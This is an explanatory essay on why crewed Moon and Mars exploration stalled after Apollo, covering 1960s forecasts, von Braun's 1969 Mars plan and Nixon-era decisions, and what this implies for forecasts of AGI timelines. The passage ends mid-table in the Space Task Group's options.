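# Why crewed Moon and Mars exploration stalled after Apollo, and what that implies for claims about AGI

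## What Apollo did and what ended in December 1972

Apollo was the programme run by NASA, the US space agency, to land people on the Moon and bring them home. It ran from 1961 to 1972 and made six landings. According to *Bubbles in Society* (2008), a study that treats Apollo as a case of collective over-enthusiasm, people in 1969 generally expected permanent stations on the Moon and Mars within about thirty years, but neither exists. After the last Apollo crew came home in December 1972, nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit, the region of space nearest the planet, until April 2026. The episode now comes up in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

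### Low Earth orbit, the Moon and Mars

Low Earth orbit is the region where space stations and most satellites fly. ESA's *Where and why we whizz around Earth* (2024) sets its upper limit at 2,000 km above the ground. Some writers set it lower, and *Orbits and Their Descriptions* (Turner, 2024), a guide from Britain's National Space Centre, puts it at around 1,000 km. The difference doesn't affect the history of Apollo. A spacecraft in this region moves at about 7.8 km per second and circles the Earth in about 90 minutes (May, 2022, *Low Earth orbit*). The International Space Station, the largest object there, flies at about 400 km, or 250 miles (ISS National Lab, 2024, *low Earth orbit*). That is far higher than airliners, which rarely climb much above 14 km, but very close to Earth compared with the Moon or Mars.

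The Moon is on average 384,400 km from Earth, according to Royal Museums Greenwich. If that distance were 1 km, the space station would orbit about a metre above the Earth's surface, and Mars would be 142 km away at its closest and more than 1,000 km away when on the far side of the Sun.

Apollo crews took about three days to reach the Moon (NASA, *Journey to the Moon*, 2017), and their longest mission lasted twelve and a half days. By NASA's estimate, a crew would need six to nine months to reach Mars. Because Earth and Mars orbit the Sun at different speeds, a good opportunity to leave Earth comes only about every two years, and the crew would also have to wait at Mars for a good opportunity to return. For the route that needs the least energy, NASA (2023) estimates a wait of 300 days or longer at Mars and about three years for the whole trip. A trip of about two years is possible, but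 *Mars Transportation* (Rucker, 2023), a briefing from NASA's Mars planning team, shows that the faster missions need vehicles with several times the mass of the International Space Station.

Rucker's briefing also puts the round-trip distance a crew would fly at about 1.9 million km for the Moon and 1.8 billion km for Mars, nearly a thousand times as far. A Moon trip always takes about the same energy, whereas a Mars trip takes 20 to 60 per cent more in some years than in others. A Mars crew in trouble could not abort quickly to Earth or call for supplies, and NASA notes that a radio message would take up to 20 minutes each way. *Overview of Crew Operations for Transit to Mars*, a NASA conference paper, puts the journey at 700 to 1,200 days, two to three times longer than any continuous human spaceflight so far. A rocket and capsule that can take a crew to the Moon are therefore far from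 able to take one to Mars, although exploration plans usually mention the Moon and Mars together.

### The Apollo record

In May 1961, President John F. Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. Apollo 11 met it in July 1969, five months before the deadline. The fullest account of the engineering is *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history of the programme's spacecraft available online from Apollo Explorer. It describes a compressed final stretch in which NASA flew five crewed missions between October 1968 and July 1969, a pace that its own planners found gruelling. Apollo 8 took three men around the Moon in December 1968, the first people to leave low Earth orbit. In March 1969, Apollo 9 stayed near the Earth and put the lunar module, the craft that would carry two men down to the surface, through everything short of a landing. George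 Mueller, who ran human spaceflight at NASA headquarters, had tentatively planned two more attempts for September and December in case Apollo 11 failed, but Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July.

The pressure then eased and the missions grew longer. Mueller had reportedly favoured three to five exploration flights a year, but the six landings came about eight months apart on average. For the flights directly after Apollo 11, NASA raised the permitted stay on the surface from 22 hours to 35, replaced a single three-hour walk with two walks totalling six hours, and let the astronauts go 900 metres from the lander instead of 100. Apollo 12 landed in November 1969 about 200 metres from Surveyor III, a robotic probe already on the surface. An explosion aboard Apollo 13 in April 1970 prevented a landing, but all three men got home. The last three missions, Apollo 15, 16 and 17, flew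 in 1971 and 1972 and carried a small electric car, built by Boeing, which let the astronauts travel farther from the lander.

Apollo 17, the last Apollo mission to the Moon, launched on 7 December 1972. According to NASA, Eugene Cernan and Harrison Schmitt, a geologist, landed in the Taurus-Littrow region four days later while Ronald Evans stayed in lunar orbit. Cernan was the last to climb back into the lander, on 14 December. The crew splashed down on 19 December, 12 days, 13 hours and 52 minutes after launch by the Naval History and Heritage Command's count.

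Apollo took 24 people to the Moon, three of them twice, and 12 walked on it, according to NASA's *Who Has Been to the Moon?*, which predates Artemis II. The 24 filled 27 seats on nine three-person flights. All 12 moonwalkers walked there within the same 41 months.

NASA originally planned three more lunar expeditions after Apollo 17. Their rockets and spacecraft were in production, and the agency had made a preliminary choice of landing sites, according to Universe Magazine's *The last humans on the Moon. History of the Apollo 17 mission* (2022). But by the time Cernan's crew took off, NASA had already turned to the Space Shuttle, a reusable craft for low Earth orbit, according to The Planetary Society's *Apollo 17*. The crew knew before they left that lunar flights were ending.

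### How long the gap lasted, and what went on during it

NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 2* (2026) reports that on 2 April 2026 Artemis II's Orion capsule fired its main engine for five minutes and 50 seconds, carrying four astronauts out of Earth orbit towards the Moon. The gap since Apollo 17's return had lasted 53 years and a little over three months. Lori Garver, a former deputy administrator of NASA, said in Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II launched on first crewed moon mission of the 21st* that more than a generation had not experienced people exploring beyond low Earth orbit.

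A second gap remains open, because nobody has stood on the Moon since Cernan. Artemis II flew past the Moon without landing or entering orbit around it, and NASA plans to attempt the next landing in 2028 (Dunn, 2026, *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown to close out*, Associated Press). It matters which gap a writer means, since the first is over and the second is approaching its fifty-fourth year.

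Spaceflight as a whole did not stagnate, despite both gaps. Hundreds of people have been to space, most of them after Apollo, and nearly all went to low Earth orbit. By December 2024, crews had lived on the International Space Station continuously for over 24 years (NASA 2024), more than twice the length of the whole Apollo programme. Satellites came into everyday use for weather forecasts, navigation and communications, and Turner counted more than 8,000 in orbit in early 2024.

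Uncrewed spacecraft also continued to travel beyond Earth orbit. The two Voyager probes left for the outer planets in 1977. The timeline in *Space AI* (2025), a survey of artificial intelligence in space work, includes the first landing on a comet, by the European probe Philae in 2014, and the first on the far side of the Moon, by China's Chang'e 4 in 2019. In 2022 NASA sent an Orion capsule around the Moon and back with nobody on board. Progress stalled specifically in sending people more than a few hundred kilometres above Earth, which the public and many experts in 1969 had taken to be the main purpose of the space programme.

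### Demonstration and sustained capability

Two terms help describe what the United States had in 1969 and no longer had in 1973. A *demonstration* is a first success that shows something can be done at least once, at some cost and risk. A *sustained capability* is the ability to do it repeatedly, reliably and at a cost that somebody keeps paying.

Apollo 11 was a demonstration. The history on Apollo Explorer calls it "an engineering confirmation that astronauts could do the job" and describes Apollo 12 to 17 as "limited exploitations of that capability". The programme as a whole is harder to classify. Five more crews landed after Apollo 11, and the only other crew sent to land, that of Apollo 13, returned safely. In the summer of 1972, an observer could reasonably have argued, on the first two parts of the definition, that the United States was able to go to the Moon more or less when it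 chose.

Apollo fell short on the third part. The programme was costing $3 billion a year by 1965, and its full cost came to about $250 billion in 2020 dollars, a figure that *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay on AI policy, uses to give a sense of scale. Much of that money went on development that did not need to be paid for again, but each further flight still had a marginal cost, the cost of flying one more time, and after Apollo 17 nobody agreed to pay it. In September 1965, four years before the first landing, NASA's deputy administrator, Hugh Dryden, already doubted that the nation would ever make another commitment like Apollo, because no one could guarantee that it would hold for eight or ten years.

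In December 1967 NASA opened a Lunar Exploration Office, whose staff studied the equipment that longer stays would require, including roving vehicles, a flying unit for short hops, an enlarged lunar module, and an uncrewed cargo lander that could have brought supplies or served as the shelter of a small base. On 23 May 1969, two months before the first landing, Mueller chose the rover, which could be carried folded in the astronauts' existing lander. According to Apollo Explorer, all discussion of cargo landers for shelters and bases then ceased. The later Apollo missions therefore gave astronauts more time on the Moon and let them cover more ground, but they were not the early stages of a base.

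The distinction applies to 2026 as well. The California Tech's *Artemis II and the Return Beyond Earth Orbit* (2026), an article in a campus newspaper, credits Artemis II with restoring a capability absent since Apollo 17 and with moving from experimental demonstration to operational architecture. That is premature on the definitions above, because one crewed flight around the Moon is a demonstration, however well it goes.

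### Why people who forecast AGI discuss the case

Apollo interests people who forecast AGI because its success did not lead to the steps that most observers expected next, a permanent base and a landing on Mars. A government had set itself an extremely hard goal, one that people had imagined for centuries, and reached it on schedule. Anyone who expects a first AGI to bring a quick run of further advances is making a forecast similar to the one that failed after 1969, though the similarity does not by itself make it wrong. Writers on AGI have also drawn on Apollo's success. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) asks how one could tell that AGI had come within reach of a crash programme, a massive state effort that would shorten a path of a decade or more to a few years. It bases "a few years" on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and took about three and a half years, and Apollo,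 which took at most eight.

AGI has no agreed definition, which makes the comparison with Apollo awkward from the start. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) traces the term to 2002, when Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss coined it for the title of a book, and applies it to adaptive, at least partly autonomous computer systems with the general cognitive abilities typical of humans. *Keep the Future Human* proposes reading AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence" and reserves the name for systems that combine all three properties to a high degree. A program that could answer almost any question at an expert's level, but acted only on instruction, would fail that test and might pass a looser one. Kennedy's goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back alive left much less room for argument about whether it had been met.

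A forecaster can also use Apollo as one case among many. A *reference class* is a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. A report on AI timelines from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy treats each calendar year, counting mainly from 1956, as one trial at building AGI, and uses reference classes to estimate the chance of success in the first trial. One of those classes is ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. On the report's preferred settings, a 1 in 100 chance in the first year implies roughly an even chance of success within the first hundred years. A forecaster can then adjust the estimate for inputs such as the number of researchers and the money spent on computation.

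Much depends on which goals are included in the class and how they are described. Landing a person on the Moon counts as a success after eight years. Some of the same engineers also wanted, during that decade, to land a person on Mars, which still has not happened more than fifty years later.

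## What was forecast before the landing, 1952 to 1969

Before Apollo 11 landed, rocket engineers, the US Army, NASA staff and panels of outside experts forecast lunar bases or flights to Mars. Their dates for a permanent lunar base ranged from 1966 to the early 1980s, and the most systematic survey of the period predicted people on Mars before 2000. Other well-placed people expected much less. The two groups disagreed more about how long the government would keep paying for rockets than about rocketry.

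### Plans of the 1950s and the timetable of 1961

Serious planning for Mars began before NASA was founded in 1958. *Eyes on the Red Planet* (Platoff, 2001), a history of human Mars planning, starts in 1952, when Wernher von Braun published *The Mars Project*. Von Braun, a German-born engineer who later led the development of Apollo's Saturn V rocket, described an expedition of seventy men in ten ships assembled in Earth orbit. He argued that the journey was possible, but in 1954 he wrote in *Collier's* that a century or more would pass before people were ready to go. In August 1969, a month after Apollo 11, he proposed a Mars landing in the early 1980s.

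Platoff found that practically all of NASA's long-term plans included a human flight to Mars as the logical step after the Moon. A set of studies in the early 1960s, called EMPIRE, examined early round trips to the planets, and a follow-on set, called UMPIRE, looked at the less favourable launch years of 1975 to 1985. Neither set committed anyone to building anything.

The Army proposed an earlier Moon landing than anyone at NASA. Its 1959 study, Project Horizon, called for two men to land in spring 1965 and for an outpost of twelve by the end of 1966. The Army never won approval to build the outpost.

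By October 1961, H. H. Koelle, one of the engineers behind Horizon, had moved to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. That month, less than five months after Kennedy set the goal of a lunar landing, Koelle presented a timetable to a meeting of the American Rocket Society. According to the Associated Press' *Space Flight Report to the Nation* (1961), he expected large space stations in 1968 or 1969, a permanent crewed station on the Moon in 1970, the first expeditions to other planets between 1972 and 1974, and a lunar settlement by 1975. He expected that by 1975 about 500 people would make the round trip to the Moon annually, and 5,000 would fly to low orbits. Apollo filled 27 seats to the Moon in total. Koelle expected rapid progress in space transport to greatly reduce the cost of each trip, but the Associated Press noted that his paper did not estimate the price of a ticket.

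Official advice ten months earlier had been much more cautious. In December 1960 a panel of President Eisenhower's science advisers reported that landing people on the Moon would cost $26 billion to $38 billion on top of the cost of flights around the Earth and the Moon, and could not happen until after 1975. Eisenhower replied that he "couldn't care less" whether a man ever got there. NASA's long-range plan assumed a budget rising gradually to $2.5 billion a year, and the White House had not approved a landing.

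The sceptics of 1960 were wrong about the landing date by at least six years, and Koelle was wrong about nearly everything that followed the landing. A political decision explains much of both errors. Kennedy's commitment raised spending far above anything in NASA's plan, and by 1965 Apollo alone was costing $3 billion a year. Koelle wrote during that rise, and his timetable depended on its continuing.

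### RAND's panels of 1963 and 1964

The fullest record of what experts expected is Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), from the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force. Gordon and Helmer asked six panels of experts to look up to fifty years ahead, one panel each on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. This was meant to keep persuasive or famous members from swaying the others.

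They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Half of these were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14.5 people answered each one. The 1964 expert opinion on lunar bases that later writers cite therefore comes from perhaps fifteen people.

Gordon and Helmer first asked panellists to name likely developments. In the second questionnaire, they listed those developments and asked how probable each one was in successive periods. From each person's answers, they worked out the year by which the development had an even chance of having happened. They reported the median of those years and the two quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. On the science panel, for example, reliable weather forecasts had a median of 1975 and quartiles of 1972 and 1988 after the second round.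 In later rounds, they showed the panel the majority view, passed on reasons from people who disagreed, and invited everyone to reconsider.

Opinions converged, and on the space panel the distance between the quartiles typically shrank to 63 per cent of its original width. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the panellists were partly reacting to one another and the organisers conceded that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions.

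Gordon and Helmer used the answers to describe the world in 1984. It would have a permanent lunar base, which the questionnaire described as ten men staying indefinitely. Crews would have flown past Mars and Venus, and laboratories would be operating in deep space. By 2000, people would have landed on Mars, which would also have permanent uncrewed research stations, and work on the Moon would include mining and making rocket propellant. For 2100, they offered only what thoughtful people found conceivable, such as regular commercial traffic to a lunar colony, a permanent base on Mars and landings on the moons of Jupiter.

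Exact figures survive for several of the space panel's items:

| Event | Median year | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed inspection of satellites, with the ability to destroy them | 1967 | 1967 to 1970 |
| Global satellite communication system | 1968 | 1967 to 1970 |
| Inspection of satellites by crews in orbit | 1970 | 1970 to 1974 |
| Propellant made on the Moon | 1990 | 1980 to 2020 |
| Commercial rocket transport between points on Earth | 2000 | 1985 to never |
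| Crewed bombardment fleet in Earth orbit | 2500 | 1990 to never |
| Military force on the Moon | never | 1999 to never |

The study shows the Mars landing as a bar on a chart that lists events in order of median date. It appears shortly before propellant production on the Moon, which has a median of 1990, and is missing from the study's picture of 1984. The panel's median for Mars therefore probably fell in the second half of the 1980s, within about twenty years of Apollo 11. The same chart places the first lunar landing between the satellite communication system, at 1968, and crewed inspections, at 1970, which matches the actual landing in 1969.

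Two patterns in the answers show how sure the experts were. First, if the median for an event lay *x* years ahead, the quartiles lay on average about two-thirds of *x* and five-thirds of *x* ahead. A median of 1984, twenty years off, would have quartiles of roughly 1977 and 1997. Second, three panels, including the space panel, also named the year by which they were 90 per cent confident of each event, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-odds year. By that ratio, someone who gave a lunar base even odds by 1984 would have been 90 per cent sure of it by 2000, and even odds on a Mars landing by 1990 would correspond to 90 per cent confidence by about 2011. Both of these later dates also passed without the event. The ratios are averages over many events, and nobody on the panel need have held exactly those views, but they make it hard to defend the forecasts as cautious guesses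 with generous margins.

In the last round, the organisers passed on a minority opinion from the panel that propellant production on the Moon was fifty years or more away, if it ever came, because carrying the machinery there would be prohibitively expensive. A minority also doubted that a permanent Mars base could come within fifty years, because of the logistics. Neither minority claimed that the project was physically impossible.

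The automation panel was first asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and the upper quartile of the replies was "never". Gordon and Helmer reworded the question to ask about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median reply was 1995. For the final round they added that "comprehends" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median then moved to 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. They offered this as an example of how clearer wording produces agreement, but the rewording also replaced a very large claim with a much smaller one, so part of the new agreement was about a different question. The experts of 1964 expected the high-scoring machine and the first people on Mars at roughly the same time, and neither forecast had come true by 1990.

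### Which steps had money behind them

A *conditional forecast* applies only if a stated condition is met, as in "A lunar base will exist by 1984 if Congress keeps funding NASA at the present rate." Without the "if" clause, the forecast is not conditional, even if the person making it has the same condition in mind.

In 1963 Faget and Purser, two senior officials at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, listed three approved developments in *From Mercury to Mars*: the one-man Mercury capsule; the two-man Gemini spacecraft, in which crews would practise meeting another craft in orbit; and Apollo. The space station, the lunar base and the interplanetary ship were under study but were "not yet approved programs". Faget and Purser thought the larger Saturn rockets could support both a station and a lunar base. But they also thought the national economy and technical resources "cannot conceivably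 support all the possible programs", and that a broad attack on space could absorb the resources of the whole nation. They advised choosing a narrow line of projects, each useful in itself and a stepping stone to the next.

Faget and Purser put Mars last in that sequence and gave no date for it. A flight past the planet might be within reach of the Saturn rockets, particularly if crews assembled the ship in Earth orbit. A landing might have to wait for nuclear propulsion. They also described a riskier way to land using chemical rockets. A second ship would follow the landing party several weeks behind and swing past Mars without stopping. The landing crew would take off in time to catch it on its way home, so the heavy return ship would never have to slow down at Mars and speed up again. Designers also lacked basic facts about Martian winds, radiation and biology. Faget and Purser admitted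 that on a fly-by, the easiest mission, the crew's measurements would in many ways be no better than those of a good uncrewed probe.

Their article also contains a general rule about forecasting, that planners traditionally overestimate progress in the near future and underestimate it in the distant future. Near-term schedules are tight because planners assume that every system will work as planned, while long-term plans leave out breakthroughs that nobody can count on. The reverse happened in crewed exploration, where the lunar landing came on time and the later steps never came. The rule describes engineering progress within a programme that continues and does not cover a programme that stops.

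Gordon and Helmer came close to identifying the same gap in their own results, though in a different field. They had asked the weapons panel for three dates for each system: one if things went on as they were, one under a crash programme, and a plain estimate of when the weapon would be ready for use. For more than half the weapons, the panel expected a crash programme to at least halve the wait. But in a few cases the plain estimate was later than the date for things as they were, which seems contradictory. The panel might have changed its mind between rounds, but Gordon and Helmer thought it more probable that the experts had earlier assumed, without being told to, that somebody would decide to build the weapon.

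The change of question also made the answers less precise, typically by about 30 per cent. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to uncertainty about whether a crash programme would happen, which the experts now had to judge for themselves. The experts agreed more about how long engineers would need than about what a government would choose to do.

Only the weapons panel answered under separate assumptions in this way. The space panel gave a single date for each event, whether or not anyone had agreed to fund it. Its answers suggest that funding mattered. For events with median dates in the next fifteen years, the quartiles were remarkably close together, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the "rather firm timetable" that the space specialists expected to keep. That timetable included Apollo, and the answers spread out for events beyond it. The study made its picture of 1984 conditional on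 avoiding a third world war, and put the odds of that at 80 to 85 per cent if present trends continued, but it set no condition about NASA's budget.

In another RAND paper, *A Program of Astronomy Research on the Moon and Its Logistics Implications*, Freeman, Moore and Schilling used a mathematical model to check whether supply flights could support the building of an observatory on the Moon. They tentatively concluded that such a programme could be feasible in the 1970s and 1980s. But they had added the observatory to a long-term plan for operating a lunar base, so their finding applied only if the base was built.

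People closer to government, such as Dryden at NASA in 1965, did question the assumption. Early in 1969, President-elect Richard Nixon's space task force opposed any immediate commitment to a large space station, although it supported more lunar exploration after the first landing. These people were thinking about appropriations, and knew no more about propulsion than Koelle or von Braun.

The RAND questionnaires asked for the probability of actual implementation, so the experts had to include the chance that nobody would pay. The forecasts as they stand therefore can't be defended on the grounds that the experts assumed continued funding and were right about the engineering. They may have been right about the engineering. Nobody tried to build a base by 1984 at Apollo's level of spending, so nobody can show that it was technically out of reach. But forecasts that assumed funding would also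 be less useful, because a planner in 1964 deciding whether to prepare for a lunar base needed a probability for the funding at least as much as a date for the hardware.

### How the forecasts scored

On space, the RAND panel did well where money was already committed. It predicted that a rendezvous in orbit, a crewed flight around the Moon and a landing would come close together in the 1960s and around 1970, and all three happened on about that schedule. It wrongly predicted that a Soviet crew would fly around the Moon before an American one. Apollo 8 went first, and no Soviet crew followed. Among the later steps it predicted, the permanent base and the crewed fly-bys of Mars and Venus had not happened by 1984, and nobody had landed on Mars by 2000.

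*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's own short retrospective, lists successful forecasts in other fields, including artificial organs, oral contraception and automated translation. It also lists failures, such as the control of gravity and of ageing, and a population forecast that was out by about eighty years. The experts expected around 8 billion people by 2100, but the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020. Bauman chose the examples for interest, so the article gives no success rate.

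In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation Kahn had co-founded after leaving RAND, published *The Year 2000*. Kahn was already famous for his work on nuclear strategy, and the book made him the leading figure in professional futurology. It lists one hundred technical innovations that he and Wiener called very likely in the last third of the century. These forecasts have since been properly checked to count how many came true.

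Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge the whole list after the century ended. Muehlhauser (2016) describes the method in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, a review for Open Philanthropy. Eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds in a range of sciences independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, a 3 meant the forecast might still come true, a 4 meant it was just wrong, and a 5 meant "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

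About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The best-rated included cheap, high-capacity communication across the world, pervasive use of computers in business, and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. The judges disagreed widely about how many of the forecasts had come true, mostly because Kahn and Wiener had worded some of them loosely, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

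The average combines fields with very different accuracy. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* Albright sorted the hundred forecasts into nine groups, among them aerospace, defence, materials, biotechnology and agriculture, and computers and communication. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct. In every other field, including aerospace, no more than 50 per cent were correct. The same two forecasters made all these predictions in the same year, presumably with the same habits of mind, so general optimism cannot fully explain their misses.

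Muehlhauser also asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that for each of their hundred items one could find a responsible opinion arguing "a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the items to come true, or that they thought 90 to 95 of them merely likely, with a probability of perhaps 65 to 90 per cent each. Muehlhauser chose the first reading because of a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. If they thought the items on this list less likely than the original hundred, they must have given each of the hundred a probability above 83 per cent.

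On that reading, at least 83 of the forecasts on the list should have come true, and about 45 did. Muehlhauser calls this extreme overconfidence and compares it with laboratory studies in which untrained people who claimed 90 per cent confidence on medium or hard questions were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. His inference relies heavily on a loose phrase about betting odds, and Kahn and Wiener said elsewhere in the book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Still, they headed the list "very likely", and they were overconfident even on the lenient reading.

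It is harder to say whether 45 per cent is a poor score in absolute terms. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to put probabilities on the same hundred items, so there is no baseline. A list of safe predictions could score 90 per cent and still be uninformative. The comparison between fields is less affected by this problem, but the computing items may have been easier.

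Albright thinks computing and communication were easier to forecast because, by 1967, the technologies behind them already showed sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost. Falling costs let more people learn to use a technology and contribute to it, which lowers the cost of the next innovation and keeps the trend going. A forecaster could extend such a trend without guessing what any one government would decide. Koelle's 1961 timetable also depended on falling costs, since 500 passengers a year could hardly fly to the Moon at Apollo's prices, but the fall he was counting on had not yet begun.

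## The Mars plan of 1969 and Nixon's refusal, 1969 to 1972

On 4 August 1969, eleven days after Apollo 11 splashed down, NASA proposed sending twelve people to Mars in 1981. Six weeks later, a White House committee recommended a Mars landing before 2000. President Nixon committed to neither, and in January 1972 he approved only the Space Shuttle. Later accounts often merge the two proposals into a single Mars plan that Nixon rejected, which makes his decision look simpler than it was.

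### The committee and what NASA wanted from it

NASA began 1969 with a shrinking budget and no Saturn V Moon rockets on order beyond the fifteen for Apollo. Each could put about 100 tons into Earth orbit. According to *Humans to Mars*, Portree's history of Mars mission planning, Mueller asked in the summer of 1968 to start buying parts for two more. James Webb, then NASA's administrator, refused on 1 August, almost a year before the first Moon landing. President Johnson, who had told Webb to accept a budget of about $4 billion, left his successor to decide what should follow Apollo.

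The Task Force on Space (1969), which warned President-elect Nixon against committing to a large space station, also thought that about $4 billion a year was enough for NASA. It advised against any new goal that was both very ambitious and on a tight schedule, such as a Mars landing before 1985, though it granted that this might be achievable.

On 13 February 1969 Nixon set up the Space Task Group to advise him on what the space program should do next. Vice President Spiro Agnew chaired it. The other voting members were Thomas Paine, who had taken over from Webb at NASA; Lee DuBridge, the President's science adviser; and Robert Seamans, Secretary of the Air Force, who stood in for the Secretary of Defense. The State Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Bureau of the Budget sent observers. Portree considers Robert Mayo, the budget director, the most influential observer. Paine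 concentrated on winning over Agnew, whose importance in the administration he overestimated.

NASA based its case to the group on the Integrated Program Plan, which Mueller's office first set out for Paine in May 1969. The plan aimed to do many jobs with a few reusable vehicles. From 1975, a Space Shuttle would carry people and cargo to low Earth orbit. The Shuttle would also launch a standard module that would serve as a space station for up to twelve people. A chemically powered "tug" would move loads between orbits and land crews on the Moon. From 1977, a nuclear-powered stage would travel between Earth orbit and lunar orbit.

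The schedule was faster than Apollo's. Between 1970 and 1975 NASA would fly a dozen more lunar expeditions and operate three small stations, one of them in orbit around the Moon. It would add a lunar base in 1978. By 1980 thirty astronauts would be living and working between the Earth and the Moon at any time. Supplying the station and the base would take 90 Shuttle flights a year.

### Von Braun's presentation of 4 August 1969

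Paine liked the plan and asked von Braun to add a Mars expedition to it while Apollo 11 was still in the news. Von Braun said he and his colleagues put the proposal together in a very few weeks. NASA's catalogue entry for a set of the charts, *Manned Mars Landing*, instead credits Agnew with demanding a plan within 30 days, but it also wrongly names Mueller as head of the Space Task Group. Portree's version is better documented. In the 55-minute presentation, Paine spoke first about exploring the solar system, von Braun described the expedition for half an hour, and Paine closed.

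Von Braun proposed two identical ships flying together, each with a crew of six. Each ship would consist of a Mission Module, where the crew would live, and three of the nuclear stages side by side. It would be about 82 metres long and 30 metres across. Upgraded Saturn V rockets would lift the modules into Earth orbit for assembly, and Shuttles would bring the crews, food, water and some of the propellant.

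The engines, called NERVA, used a uranium reactor. Liquid hydrogen would flow through the reactor, heat up, expand and rush out of the nozzle, pushing the ship forward. Unlike a chemical rocket, a nuclear rocket doesn't need oxygen, because it burns nothing, and it gets more push from each ton of propellant. Even so, hydrogen would have made up three-quarters of each ship's weight at departure.

| Date | Event | Mass of each ship |
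|---|---|---|
| 12 November 1981 | Departure from Earth orbit | 800 tons, then 337.5 without the two outer stages |
| 9 August 1982 | Arrival in Mars orbit | 325 tons |
| 28 October 1982 | Departure from Mars orbit | 190 tons |
| 28 February 1983 | Flight past Venus | not stated |
| 14 August 1983 | Return to Earth orbit | 80 tons |

At departure the two outer stages of each ship would fire, shut down and separate. They would then turn round, brake into a long elliptical orbit around the Earth, and return a few days later to the space station, where crews would prepare them for another flight. The central stage and the Mission Module would coast for nine months, and the central stage would then fire to put the ship into orbit around Mars.

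The crews would spend two days choosing landing sites and then send down twelve robotic probes to fetch samples. They would study the samples in sealed laboratories on board, because nobody knew whether Mars had organisms that might harm people. If the samples looked safe, three men would descend in a 47.5-ton lander, the Mars Excursion Module, and stay for 30 to 60 days. They would study the geology, look for life and drill for water, which later expeditions might turn into rocket fuel. The second ship's lander would stay in reserve, and one man could fly it down to rescue a stranded party.

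On the way home the ships would pass Venus and use its gravity to slow their approach to Earth and save propellant. The crews would go into quarantine at the space station before a Shuttle brought them down. The whole journey would take 640 days. Von Braun's plan also included further expeditions during the 1980s and a base for fifty people on Mars in 1989.

The lander was the only vehicle in the design with no use besides the Mars mission. NASA would need the Shuttle, the station module and the nuclear stage anyway for its work near the Earth and the Moon. On von Braun's timetable, the government would therefore not effectively commit itself to Mars until 1974, when it had to approve the lander. He expected NASA's budget to peak at $7 billion a year in 1975. Paine, in his closing remarks, spoke of about $9 billion in the second half of the decade.

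None of the main vehicles existed. A NERVA engine had run for an hour on the ground in December 1967 but had never flown, because Johnson had cancelled the planned test flight in 1963. The Shuttle existed only as a set of studies. Staff at the Bureau of the Budget thought it highly unlikely that NASA could build a Shuttle in five years or leave for Mars in 1981. The Shuttle later took about nine years from approval to first flight, which suggests that the 1981 date left very little room for delay. It doesn't prove the date was impossible, because NASA built the Shuttle with far less money than von Braun had assumed.

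Opposition began inside the committee. Seamans brought a letter to the same meeting in which he argued that the nation should not commit itself to Mars before establishing that the mission was feasible and needed. He wanted careful lunar exploration, one flight at a time, and a study of whether a new transport system could cut the cost of reaching orbit by a factor of ten or more. That same week, the robotic probes Mariner 6 and Mariner 7 flew past Mars and photographed a cratered landscape that looked much less hospitable to life than many people had hoped.

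### What the Space Task Group recommended

The group's members met on 3 September to settle their differences. They agreed to favour new vehicles over continued use of Apollo's, to build a station and Shuttle eventually, and to keep Mars as a long-term aim. They also agreed not to recommend any particular programme, which let each keep his own view about pace and money. Heppenheimer's *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history of how the Shuttle won approval, gives the fullest account of what happened next. John Ehrlichman, one of Nixon's closest aides, told Agnew that there was no money for Mars and that the President did not want a Mars trip among the recommendations. By Ehrlichman's account, Agnew gave in within the hour and offered to list the trip as "Technically Feasible" instead of recommending it.

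The published text does not fully support this. The Space Task Group's *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), which Nixon received on 15 September, still recommended "a manned Mars mission before the end of this century as the first target". The group believed NASA could land people there within 15 years. But it called Mars "a goal, not an immediate program commitment" and warned against sacrificing other work to it when money was short. The report no longer included the 1981 departure as a formal option.

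They offered three options, and described two extremes in order to reject them:

| Programme | Station in Earth orbit | Lunar base | First Mars mission | NASA's yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum pace (rejected) | As early as technology allowed | As early as technology allowed | 1981 | More than the group expected to be available |
| Option I | 50-person base | Orbiting station and surface base | Mid-1980s | $4 billion, rising to $8–10 billion in 1980 |
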